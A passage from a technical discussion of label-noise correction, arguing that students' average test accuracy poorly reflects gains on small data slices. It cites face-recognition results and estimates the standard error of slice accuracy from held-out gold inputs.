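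Average accuracy barely reflects changes in small regions. If B contained 200 of the 10,000 inputs instead of 2,000, raising the student's accuracy there from 30 to 100 per cent would add only 1.4 points to the average. Zhu and colleagues' single-matrix students varied by more than that between runs at 60 per cent noise. The average can also rise without any improvement in the worst region, since a finer matrix may add a point by helping slightly everywhere else.

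The three papers that compare global and finer matrices all report the student's average accuracy on a general test set. The face experiments come closest to measuring accuracy within a slice, because some of their test sets contain only difficult pairs, such as photographs of the same person at different ages or from different angles. On MS1MV0, using three matrices instead of one added 1.0 points on the cross-age test and 1.4 on the cross-pose test. These groups are hard for face recognition in general, and nobody checked whether the web labels were worse for them.

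Kim and colleagues measured errors by group, but they corrected a classifier's predictions and did not train a student on corrected labels. Thapaliya and colleagues counted right and wrong label changes, which measures label accuracy.

Anyone who cares about a slice therefore has to hold out gold inputs from it. With 20 of them, the student's accuracy on the slice has a standard error of up to 11 points, which is small enough to confirm a rise from 30 to 70 per cent but not one from 50 to 60.
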